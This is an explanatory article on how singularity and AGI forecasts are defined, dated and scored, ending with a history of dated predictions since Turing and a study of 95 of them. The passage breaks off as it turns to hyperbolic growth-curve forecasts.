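# Forecasts of the technological singularity and the 2050 date: how they are made and how they have fared

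## What a singularity forecast predicts

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast or becomes too strange for people to foresee what comes next. In most versions of the idea, this happens because artificial intelligence (AI) reaches human ability and then helps design better machines, until people can no longer control the progress they began. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in a related sense in the 1950s, according to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. Since then, mathematicians, roboticists, economists and AI companies have forecast dates for the event or for steps leading to it. Many of those dates are close to 2050, and some are before 2030.

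Singularity dates are hard to compare because forecasters are dating different things, often under the same name. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity, but added that there was no single tipping point. Whether he is right depends almost entirely on how "singularity" is defined.

### Three meanings of one word

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". His argument requires only a machine good enough at design to start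 the process, regardless of how fast technology was advancing beforehand.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, emphasized the limit to prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point at which "our models must be discarded" because minds greater than human ones would be driving events. Such minds might arise from computers, from large networks together with their users, from close links between people and computers, or from biological improvements to the human brain. Vinge insisted on superhuman intelligence because he thought that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches.

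The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his forecast on the pace of technology in general. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argued that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade and that the power of information technology doubles about every year. On this account, growth stays finite but looks vertical to people without enhanced minds. The event is therefore hard to date, because an exponential curve has no special point at which it turns upward, and the apparent bend moves when the chart's vertical scale changes. Kurzweil also distinguished human-level AI from the singularity. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, by the end of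 the 2020s, and near-vertical growth to come later, before the middle of the century.

Any of these can happen without the others. The number of computers on the internet doubled every year in the 1980s, as Kurzweil points out, but human engineers did all the work, so technology accelerated without self-improving machines. The chess computer Deep Blue is a small example of Vinge's limit, because a spectator would have to play at its level to know where it would move, but it never designed its own successor. An intelligence explosion could start in a single laboratory after years of technological stagnation. Vinge also sketched a future with very powerful hardware and no singularity, in which nothing ever "wakes up", engineers can no longer manage the complexity of their designs, and the result is a golden age that is also the end of progress.

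The Deep Blue example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sorted singularity writing into these same camps in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. His main complaint was that the strong versions of the three ideas conflict, although the modest versions support one another. For example, describing the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge, because it predicts the behaviour of minds he considers unpredictable. It also contradicts Good, because faster designers should make computing power grow faster than the trend. Kurzweil does extend the trend this way, projecting that by the end of the century machine intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.

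The objection seems right, so a trend line may indicate when AI will reach some threshold but is a poor guide to what comes after. Vinge's position goes too far, though, because a spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict, with some confidence, that Deep Blue will win.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divides the term slightly differently, into three senses. In the loose sense, ever-faster change has unpredictable consequences. The core sense is Good's intelligence explosion. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The infinity comes from assuming that computing speed doubles after every two years of work and that the workers are AIs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling then takes two years, the next takes one, and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics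 rules out the infinity, as Chalmers grants, but the core sense doesn't depend on it.

### The events that get dates

Few quantitative forecasts date "the singularity" itself. Forecasters instead pick an event that can be tested for in some way, and the forecast date depends heavily on which event they pick. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, sets out eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and related concepts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of AI progress, mostly drops the term AGI and defines narrower milestones.

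The table lists events roughly from least to most demanding. Transformative AI is listed separately at the bottom because its test is economic.

| Event | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AGI | AI can do most intellectual work at or above human level |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would give up all its human researchers rather than do without the AI |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | AI equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work |
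| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could take over every occupation completely |
| Superintelligence | AI is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did |

The order of these milestones is only rough. A superhuman AI researcher needs great depth in one field, so it might arrive while AI still fails at many ordinary jobs. Superintelligence might also come before HLMI, because it refers only to cognitive ability. HLMI, read literally, covers every task, including physical ones such as plumbing, so a superintelligent system with clumsy robots would not qualify.

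AGI has the vaguest definition. OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", leaves open which work counts and how much is "most". In early 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that an existing model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, already met it. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, pointing out that the model could not yet run a vending machine profitably. Nobody can say whether a forecast of AGI came true if informed people can't agree whether AGI has arrived.

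One answer is to replace the threshold with a score. Sarma and colleagues describe a scheme by Dan Hendrycks and others that splits general intelligence into ten domains, borrowed from the psychology of human intelligence, and tests AI on each. In 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% and the later GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious gaps in areas such as long-term memory. The score tracks progress, but a forecaster still has to decide what score counts as general intelligence.

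The problem with HLMI is that it has two definitions. In a survey published in 2016, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed AI researchers in 2023, asked about unaided machines outperforming humans at every task. The often-quoted median of 2047 is for this second, much stricter definition. Sarma and colleagues use both definitions in different parts of their review. (Language models drafted most of its text, and the human authors checked it.)

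The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation is a bit strained, because the question, as the AI Futures Project reports it, was when all occupations would become "fully automatable", which on its face concerns what machines could do. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to fill every occupation too, and the definitions alone don't explain the gap.

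The test for a superhuman AI researcher is meant to avoid such trouble by relying on a choice the leading AI company would make. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an earlier milestone, the automated coder, as the point at which that company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The entry in the table applies the same test to research. The test measures usefulness in real work, whereas a benchmark might measure only skill at the benchmark, but no company is likely to make the choice in public.

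Definitions of superintelligence vary just as widely. The AI Futures Project requires an AI to exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. Chalmers requires it to exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. A forecaster could reasonably expect the two to arrive years apart.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Much of the remaining confusion comes from forecasters dating different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability arrives when the first system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when that ability is part of widely used products or ordinary work. Social transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or international politics become large enough to measure.

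AGI, HLMI and superintelligence are capability events, but transformative AI is a social transformation, defined by its effect on the economy. Forecasters usually define that effect as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, though some instead use the automation of a large share of cognitive work. Transformative AI could arrive before AGI if many narrower systems spread quickly and their effects add up, or long after AGI if companies, regulators and customers are slow to change.

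In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. With the same delay, AGI built in 2030 would produce measurable gains between 2050 and 2070. But software can spread faster because it uses existing networks, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in 2022. Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI, unlike electricity, might speed up its own adoption. Computer scientists usually forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy, so a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 can both be right.

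This distinction matters in practice. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations differed greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Someone worried about a dangerous capability needs to know when it first exists, perhaps in a laboratory closed to outsiders, while a planner of retraining programmes for workers can wait and watch the labour market.

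### Reading the numbers

A forecast of an uncertain date is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The figures people quote, such as "a 20% chance by 2030" or a median date (the year when the probability reaches 50%), are points on that curve. A survey can ask for the probability by a given year or for the year when the probability reaches a given level. The two questions should produce the same curve, but people's answers differ a lot depending on which one they are asked. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason for not simply deferring to expert surveys.

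A 10–90% range runs from the year the forecast probability reaches 10% to the year it reaches 90%, leaving a 20% chance that the event falls outside it. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, gave full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The range extends about five years before the median and more than fifty years after it, so the median alone doesn't show how much later than 2032 Lifland thinks full automation could come.

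Lifland's model, run with his own inputs, gave a median of late 2030 and a 90% date of 2062. In his own forecast, he moved both dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. A model's output and its builder's opinion are therefore separate forecasts.

His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 94%, whereas someone with a median forecast of 2050 puts it at 50%. Both could sincerely say that they "expect AGI by 2050", even though their forecasts differ greatly.

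Some forecasts give no probabilities. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he did not say whether "surprised" meant one chance in five or one in a hundred.

Many forecasts also carry a condition, and the condition is easy to lose in quotation. Some assume that the event will happen at some point and ask only when. Let *p* be the probability that it ever happens, and let *G*(*t*) be the probability that it happens by year *t* given that it happens at all. Then:

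probability of the event by year *t* = *p* × *G*(*t*)

A forecaster might be 70% sure that human-level AI will ever exist and give a median of 2050 assuming it will. The overall probability of human-level AI by 2050 is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The overall median falls later, in the year when *G* reaches about 71%. If the forecaster thinks human-level AI will more likely than not never exist, there is no overall median, although the conditional median is still defined.

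Other conditions concern the state of the world. Chalmers argues that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a loss of interest, or deliberate prevention. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment in AI and its improvement will continue in some form, but say that another slump in AI research remains plausible. These assumptions are sensible ways to keep the question manageable, but a reader who wants to know what will happen also has to account for the chance that they are wrong.

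### From human-level AI to an explosion

An intelligence explosion may come well after human-level AI, so the two need separate forecast dates. In Chalmers's account, AI as intelligent as an average human will be followed soon by AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that by superintelligence. He cautiously takes "soon" to mean within decades, though he thinks years would not be unreasonable. On the cautious reading, human-level AI in 2050 is compatible with superintelligence in 2100.

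Getting past human-level intelligence requires a method that researchers can keep improving. Chalmers gives brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, as an example of a method with a limit. It would produce a human-level mind, but beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of the same brain would be no more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising because researchers can keep improving both the learning algorithm and the training.

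The larger step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This assumption connects a forecast of human-level AI to a forecast of an intelligence explosion, and it may be false. Suppose that a 10% improvement makes possible only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. The machines would keep improving forever, but the total gain over the first machine would never exceed about 21%. More intelligent systems also might not be much better at designing their successors.

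Even forecasters who take the explosion seriously leave room for a disappointing one. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, superintelligence sometimes follows a superhuman AI researcher within months, and sometimes the process fizzles out until more computing power becomes available. Lifland put the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under three years at 60%. Combine that with his even odds on automated coding by mid-2032, treating the two as independent, and the chance that coding is automated by then and superintelligence follows within three years comes to about 30%. (The model links early arrival with fast progress afterwards, which would push the figure up somewhat.)

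How long the gap lasts also depends on which kinds of work AI has to speed up. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes an explosion that better software could drive alone from one that also needs better chip designs and one that needs faster chip production as well. Software improvements take effect once developers have trained a new model. Chip production has the longest delays, because it depends on new factories. Two forecasters could agree on when AI will match human researchers and still differ by years on the timing of what follows, because one thinks better software is enough and the other doesn't.

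People who agree about when AGI will arrive can still disagree almost completely about the world it will lead to. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Cotra described people who accept AGI in 2030 but expect the change from 2025 to 2050 to resemble the change from 2000 to 2025. They think AGI will merely keep the mild improvement going. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers, a change she likens to 10,000 years of progress.

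### Why 2050 is a puzzle

In 1999 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level machines by 2040 and machines far beyond humans by 2050. Kurzweil predicted near-vertical technological growth before the middle of the century. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to a human brain, and got a median date of 2050. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047. These dates are close together, but they are not all for the same event, so they should not be treated as several lines of evidence for one moment.

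But these dates are for different events: machines far beyond humans, a general acceleration of technology, an economic transformation, and machines that outdo people at every task. Cotra forecast transformative AI, as the AI Futures Project notes, though Sarma and colleagues describe the result as a date for AGI. If the economy took as long to adopt HLMI as American factories took to adopt electricity, the productivity gains from HLMI in 2047 would appear between about 2067 and 2087, well after Cotra's median. The dates support one another only if the delays between these events shrink to a few years, and they conflict if the delays are long.

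The methods are also not all independent. Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra each based their forecasts on the computing power of the human brain, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had started from different places. The survey comes from a different source, but a similar survey of researchers only a year earlier had a median of 2060.

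## Dates named by individuals since 1950

Alan Turing made the first well-known dated forecast of machine intelligence. In his imitation game, the original Turing test, an interrogator questions a machine and a person in writing and has to tell which is which. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. Neither prediction requires a machine as intelligent as a person, and a machine could meet the first by fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes.

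Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view, but he estimated the size of the job. He thought speed was no obstacle because the parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He guessed that 10⁹ binary digits of memory would be enough, about half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and 10⁷ was already practicable. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might finish the programming if they threw nothing away. The arithmetic is right (it comes to about 1.1 billion digits with no days off), but he chose the number of workers, so it shows only that fifty years was feasible. He then proposed programming something like a child's mind and teaching it, as a quicker method.

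No program met the standard by 2000. Large language models, which can hold such a conversation, arrived more than twenty years later and use far more than a billion binary digits of memory. Their developers train them instead of writing out their knowledge by hand, so Turing was more accurate about the method than about the date or the memory.

### The early optimists

Other pioneers expected more progress, and expected it sooner. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) describes a 1957 talk that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote with Allen Newell and delivered himself. Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He set no year for that, but he predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years.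 Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, thirty years after that deadline.

Simon's most famous forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often give it a deadline of 1985, counting from a 1965 book. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. He also points out that Simon expected people to keep many jobs, because employers would automate the work in which machines had the largest advantage and leave people the rest, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting anything like HLMI. That reading seems generous, because Simon expected limits on which jobs would be profitable to automate but not on what machines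 would be able to do, and he was wrong about machines' abilities by either deadline.

I. J. Good revised his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978, "for what it is worth", and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He argued that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more and a baby Newton's only slightly more than that.

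In his 1965 paper, which introduced the term "intelligence explosion", Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built by the end of the twentieth century. By 1970 he had settled on 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates have passed. Good did not treat the forecast as safe to rely on, though. In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), he argued that even a small chance of an early arrival justified discussing safeguards, because the consequences would be so large.

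Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33, and he died in 2016 without seeing it. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Even on the longest reasonable reading, that deadline passed by the end of the 1990s, and the forecast failed.

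The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said so and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach called Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, and described it wandering the halls, though one of its builders said nobody had demonstrated it to him. Minsky later recalled that his view at the time matched John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years. The earliest version of that remark Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977, so it may reflect the two men's views after the disappointments of the 1970s more than their earlier ones.

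Part of the optimism came from chess. Some early researchers believed that understanding how great players play chess would explain the core of human thought, and that the same principles would apply to everything else. Many also thought it would take only a few years to work out how people think. If both beliefs had been true, twenty years would have been a sensible estimate.

### How many people believed them

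Muehlhauser argues that this record makes the field as a whole look more overoptimistic than it was. The vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast, and the famous quotations come from a handful of people. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success", and that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

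John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, was more sceptical. When McCarthy told him at the 1961 discussion that his picture of computing was almost completely false, Pierce said he was not at all converted. Minsky then suggested that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. (A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.) Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

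The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most thorough early critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, for RAND in 1965. Historians disagree about its quality. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors, but after reading the report he found its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers of the time hardly answered them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the report as one of its five case studies.

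Muehlhauser also tried to judge what he would have believed at the time. He thinks that with less than fifteen hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he could easily have come to share their optimism. With more than forty hours, his views would probably have been close to those of Shannon and Pierce. He admits that this is only a guess, because he can't read Dreyfus without knowing what happened next.

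The evidence that a few researchers made incautious forecasts is stronger than the evidence that most were cautious. Pierce said he was no expert on computers, and Muehlhauser found only one early AI scientist, Shannon, who expressed clear doubts about the pace of progress. Researchers who published nothing on the question may have doubted the optimistic forecasts, agreed with them or had no interest in dates. The best figures come from a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27% expected adult human-level machines within twenty years and 42% expected them to take more than fifty. But some of the early enthusiasm had worn off by then.

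After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a couple of decades. Excitement about AI returned in the early 1980s, but mostly about expert systems, programs that apply the rules of a specialized task such as configuring computer orders. In 1984, researchers who worried that this excitement would end badly coined the phrase "AI winter" for a collapse in funding and interest. The next people to name dates for human-level AI relied mainly on the falling price of computing.

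### Dates from the price of computing

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, considered both software and hardware in his forecast. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists a series of milestones. The first was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take one to fifty years, and more probably two to twenty-five. Machines that could improve themselves and read almost any English text might follow five to ten years later, and a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in science and mathematics a few years after that. If "a few" means three, his more probable figures put the human-level machine between 1995 and 2023, and his widest range extends to 2048.

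He then asked what would happen once machines joined the computer scientists who make computers cheaper. Let *c* be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. With *R* for the rate of spending on machine researchers, Solomonoff wrote two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The first equation means that the community grows faster when computing is cheap. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when the community is large. Solomonoff set *A* to about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years, as he believed was happening. Combining the equations gives:

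d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Because the growth rate rises with the square of *c*, the community reaches infinite size after a finite time. This takes about 4.6 years if *R* is 1, meaning a year's spending at the starting prices would buy machines equal to the whole human community. It takes about 11 years if *R* is 0.1 and 21.5 if *R* is 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long.

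To turn this into a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would then have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes *R* equal to 0.1 and puts the "infinity point" around 2036. Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" and expected at least a hundredfold growth in the community instead.

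The calculation estimates when the hardware would be affordable, assuming the software already existed. His range for the software was so wide that the year 2036 is much less informative than it seems. In an afterthought, he said that his estimate of the hardware cost might be three to ten times too low, which at the rate of progress he assumed would mean a delay of roughly six to thirteen years. But he also thought he might have overestimated the size of machine needed by at least as much, because parts of one machine would work together better than separate people do. His forecast is still open. Language models can now process almost any English text, and he was right that this would require learning, but it is debatable whether anyone has found his general theory.

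Vernor Vinge also relied on the hardware trend. In 1993 he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The critic Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge also gave a range of calendar years, 2005 to 2030. The two versions differ slightly, because the thirty years ended in 2023 and the range runs to the end of 2030. Vinge was right that such intelligence would not arrive before 2005. Few of the other forecasts here included an earliest date.

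In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, calculated a more aggressive date of 2021 from the computing speeds of the day, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. That year passed with no singularity. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then in his twenties, argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, so by about 2033. His later paper *When Machines Outsmart Humans* made the milder claim that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear" within half a century, or near 2050.

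In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2028. Because he gave even odds, the forecast would not be wrong if human-level AI arrived in 2029 or 2035, though it would be less impressive.

The table gives the time between when each forecast was made and the date the forecaster named. Where a forecaster named a range, the table uses the midpoint.

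| Forecast | Event | Date | Years ahead | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Machine fools 30% of interrogators | About 2000 | 50 | Missed |
| Good, 1959 | Useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | 21 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any human work | 1980 | 20 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 1978 | 16 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Up to 35 | Missed |
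| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | About 25 | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | 24 | Missed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Runaway growth in machine research | About 2036 | 51 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | 24 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | 25 | Missed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Up to 35 | Open |
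| Legg, 2011 | Roughly human-level AI | 2028 (median) | 17 | Open |

### Ninety-five predictions as data

A dozen famous forecasts are a poor sample, because people remember the ones that make good stories. For the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature systematically and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

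Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, Armstrong used that year, and for a collection of expert opinions he used the median expert's date. If someone dated only superintelligence or only a partial form of AI, he took that date unchanged, reasoning that these two kinds of prediction were rare and about equally common. Some phrases required judgement, since "within thirty years" can mean a range or an end date.

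Depending on the phrase chosen and which of these rules is applied, a single forecaster can fall below, inside or above the cluster that the study is best known for. For Vinge's window, the midpoint rule gives 2017, 24 years after he wrote. His other phrase, "during the next thirty years", gives 30 years if it is an end date and 15 if it is a range.

That cluster lies 16 to 25 years after the date of prediction. It contains 21 of the 62 predictions (34%) that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. The rest were spread widely, and predictions often differed by fifty years. A popular explanation is that forecasters who say "twenty years" can claim to work on something important without risking a public failure before their career ends. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer this range.

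Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement on tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, and forecasting human-level AI does neither. They also distinguished "grind", meaning steady work with a predictable output, from insight. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to forecast when someone will solve a famous problem. Hardware improvement is grind, so forecasters can use its trend to date human-level AI only if no new ideas are needed. Solomonoff allowed for a missing idea by giving it a separate, very wide time range. Many forecasters who extrapolated computing power made no such allowance.

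The study's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data set had no column for whether a person was an expert. But it had one for how the person had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that entry. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it.

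The "expert authority" label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An expert who presented a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others each appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, appeared under "expert authority". Given this sorting, the similarity between the two groups is not surprising.

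Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them, and the groups now looked different.

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages come from small samples, as Armstrong warned, but he still saw a tendency to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others". The tendency is modest among ordinary AI researchers, who made nearly as many predictions for more than 75 years ahead as for 10 to 25. It is strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI or write about the future. Some of them probably made that choice because they already expected AGI soon, so the figures don't show that expertise makes people optimistic.

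Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed had set their dates about as many years ahead as the rest, and took this as a sign that current forecasts might share the same faults. That inference is weak because by 2012 a prediction could have failed only if its date had passed, which excludes every long-range forecast made in recent decades. A set of failed predictions will therefore include many short-range ones, even if the people who make short-range predictions are no worse at forecasting than others.

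### Predictions and lifetimes

A less charitable theory is that people predict the singularity will come soon enough to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would one day copy their minds into computers. The dates they predicted fell close to their own seventieth birthdays. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date the forecaster could live to see.

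Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of their predictions. They subtracted the forecaster's expected year of death from the predicted date of AI, so a prediction that fit the Maes-Garreau law perfectly would score zero. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) came within five years of zero. The rest were scattered on both sides, so forecasters were not generally placing AI at the end of their own lives.

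The test rules out the law as Kelly stated it, but in a looser version people simply predict the event within their lifetime. A 35-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years counts against the strict law and for the loose one. The loose version is harder to use as evidence of wishful thinking, because most forecasters are young or middle-aged, and anyone that age who expects AI in about twenty years, for good reasons or bad, will usually expect to live to see it. To show that hope drives the dates, a researcher would need to find that older forecasters give nearer dates than younger ones with the same information.

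### Who gets into the collection

All these results depend on which predictions the searchers found. Muehlhauser examined an edited version of the collection with 65 forecasts and found that about 70% came from three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close circle of futurists who had debated the singularity on mailing lists since the 1990s and influenced one another, so their dates are not independent. The other 23 came from interviews by one blogger, Alexander Kruel, in 2011 and 2012.

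The search was skewed in the same direction. The institute that paid for it had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, belonged to the circle of futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with contacts in machine learning would have found a rather different set of forecasts. He came across several suitable forecasts that the collection lacked, and often found that secondary sources had misreported the originals. The edited collection has only three forecasts made from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. It omits Solomonoff's 1985 paper, which has a whole section on dates.

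Armstrong's rule for collections of opinion also gives a survey of 67 scientists the same weight as one guess by Good. Good and Kurzweil each count more than once because they published more than once. Someone who thinks AI is centuries away has less reason to write about it, so the collected dates are probably earlier than researchers in general expected, although nobody knows by how much.

### Always twenty years away

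The old joke that AI is always twenty years away could mean that most forecasts at any given time are for about twenty years ahead, or that each forecaster's date slips by a year every year. At most a third of the 95 predictions fit the first meaning. I. J. Good's forecasts fit the second quite well. Between 1959 and 1970, his central estimate slipped 14 years, from about 1980 to 1994.

Recent forecasts fit neither meaning of the joke. Although they concern different events, they don't cluster around twenty years ahead, and their dates don't keep receding. Cotra's 2020 median for transformative AI was thirty years ahead. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put high-level machine intelligence 24 years ahead, close to the traditional figure, but the survey a year earlier had put it 38 years ahead, so the forecast date moved 13 years earlier in one year. In December 2025, Lifland's median for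 fully automated coding, a narrower milestone than human-level AI, was under seven years ahead. Sam Altman now puts the singularity at zero years away.

The missed dates are evidence against the methods behind them. Simon and Good relied on an impression of rapid progress, and Yudkowsky relied on a hardware trend without accounting for ideas that were still missing. But the number of misses proves less than it seems to, because until human-level AI arrives, the only forecasts that can have failed are those that were too early. Even an unbiased group of forecasters, half of them too early and half too late, would have a record of nothing but misses until then.

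## Growth curves that reach infinity at a finite date

Some forecasters have dated a singularity without forming any view about machines. They fit a curve to a long record of human population or economic output and find the date when the curve becomes infinite. Solomonoff's equation for machine research also had an infinity point, but he guessed most of its numbers, whereas these forecasters estimated theirs from centuries of history. Their dates run from 2004 to beyond 2050, and the most famous, 13 November 2026, has just passed.

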